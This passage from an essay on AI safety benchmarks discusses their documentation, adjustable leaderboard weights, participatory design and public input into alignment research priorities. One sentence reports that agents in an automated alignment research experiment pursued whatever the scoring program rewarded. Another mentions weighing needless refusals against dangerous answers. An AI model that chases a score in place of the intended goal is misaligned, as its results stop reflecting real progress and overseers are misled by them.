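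Some benchmark makers were already doing parts of this. Of the 210 benchmarks in the survey, 72 include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. One medical benchmark links its fairness scores to established clinical measures, and another benchmark repeats its human evaluations every two months. These examples show that the recommendations are practical, but they came earlier, so they aren't evidence that anyone has adopted them. The recommendations date from 2026, so it is early to judge their influence.

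One obstacle is the work that better benchmarks require. The mental health benchmark needed survey data on teenagers, expert judgments and estimates of each chatbot's audience, none of which is needed for a list of prompts with a pass rate. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 critiques of benchmarks and links poor documentation partly to the low status of work on datasets compared with building models. Better benchmarks would therefore require more of the work that the field rewards least. Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. Publishing the models' raw answers would help, since anyone could rescore old models with new scoring weights, but it wouldn't help when the questions change.

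A better benchmark changes what research rewards only if people use it to make decisions. Branford and Kraft observe that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws hasn't made them less important, partly because the field lacks a better alternative. Regulators have more leverage than critics. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to inform several parts of the European Union's AI Act, including its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. If regulators accepted only safety tests with stated blind spots and justified severity grades, companies would have a reason to pay for such tests, but also to lobby for easy ones.

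Automated alignment research would respond to a new score much faster. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents pursued whatever the scoring program rewarded. Adding severity weights to that program would change the agents' goal immediately, without any need to persuade reviewers, but mistakes in the weights would take effect just as quickly.

### Letting users set the weights

Benchmark makers could follow all ten recommendations and still control the final score. Leaderboards with adjustable weights give some of that control to users. Dynaboard let users decide how much accuracy, robustness and efficiency should count. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) later built a tool, presented in *Who Defines "Best"?*, that lets users choose which kinds of questions matter to them and see how the models' ranking changes.

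The data are 135,634 human judgments collected on the Arena platform, then called LMArena, between April and July 2025. About 30 percent of the prompts concern programming or AI. More than 1,000 are just greetings, and people picked a winner in 79 percent of those comparisons even though the replies were often nearly identical. The standard ranking counts these votes. A lawyer using the tool could ignore the greetings and programming questions and give more weight to legal ones.

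Ten people tried the tool, and the team reports that it helped them interpret the rankings more critically. This is a reasonable first test of whether people can use such a tool, but it doesn't show that they chose better models or that developers would respond. Changing the weights also can't make up for missing data. If few people asked about a rare disease, a ranking based on those questions will be mostly noise. If the voters preferred confident answers to correct ones, no choice of weights will remove that bias.

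Letting users set the weights has a more basic problem for safety, because the person who chooses a model is often not the one it harms. An employer buying software to monitor staff might give privacy no weight, and the staff would have no say. User-set weights are much better suited to choosing a writing assistant than to choices that affect other people. They also make it easier for companies to search for a combination of weights that ranks their own model first. A leaderboard could reduce both problems by setting minimum weights for harm to others and publishing a default ranking.

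This approach changes how people combine existing measurements, and it could change what research rewards if many buyers used it. It would be easy to try in alignment research. A safety leaderboard could let users choose how much weight to give needless refusals relative to dangerous answers, while keeping a minimum standard for the most serious harms.

### Giving the public a say

Participatory benchmark design involves the people a system may affect before anyone calculates a score. For instance, patients might help write the scenarios for a medical chatbot and say which errors worry them most. Yu and colleagues recommend asking affected communities whether test scenarios match the harms they experience. They also suggest a public portal where people could submit newly discovered failures and get credit for them. When groups disagree about how harmful an answer is, Yu and colleagues would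 treat the disagreement as information instead of averaging it away.

Consulting communities about a benchmark could change both its stated values and how it measures them. But consultation takes time and money, and a handful of volunteers may not represent their community. Developers could also advertise the consultation while ignoring what people said. Publishing what participants asked for alongside what the benchmark finally included would make that harder. Branford and Kraft note that people with low and unstable pay already do much of the work of writing and labeling test items, so participation without pay or influence could simply add to their work.

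The philosopher Philip Kitcher extends the idea from tests to the whole research agenda. In his ideal of "well-ordered science", research pursues the questions that representatives of the public would choose after careful discussion. They would start with their own wishes, learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another's needs, and revise their priorities. The result could differ greatly from an opinion poll, which records what people want before they have learned much about the options. Kitcher offers this as a standard for judging an agenda and doesn't require anyone to hold the discussion, but a citizens' panel could approximate it.

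A panel on alignment might learn that interpretability is the largest topic in recent safety research and ask whether that focus fits the harms people most want to prevent. It might approve of it, since understanding models could help with many dangers at once. If a funder followed the panel's priorities, the panel would change researchers' rewards directly, by changing which work gets funded.

The usual objection is that researchers need freedom to follow ideas whose value nobody else can see yet. In the late 1990s, most experts would probably have told a panel that neural networks were a poor bet. This is a good reason to reserve some money for unpopular ideas, which a well-informed panel could do. It is a weaker reason to leave things as they are, because alignment researchers already depend heavily on a few companies and grantmakers. Capture is harder to prevent, because a panel has to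 learn about alignment from experts, many of whom work for the companies whose products are at issue. Letting the panel call its own witnesses, including critics, would reduce the risk.

Alignment researchers have tried public participation on the smaller question of how one model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The participants had no say in which alignment problems researchers work on or what counts as solving them.
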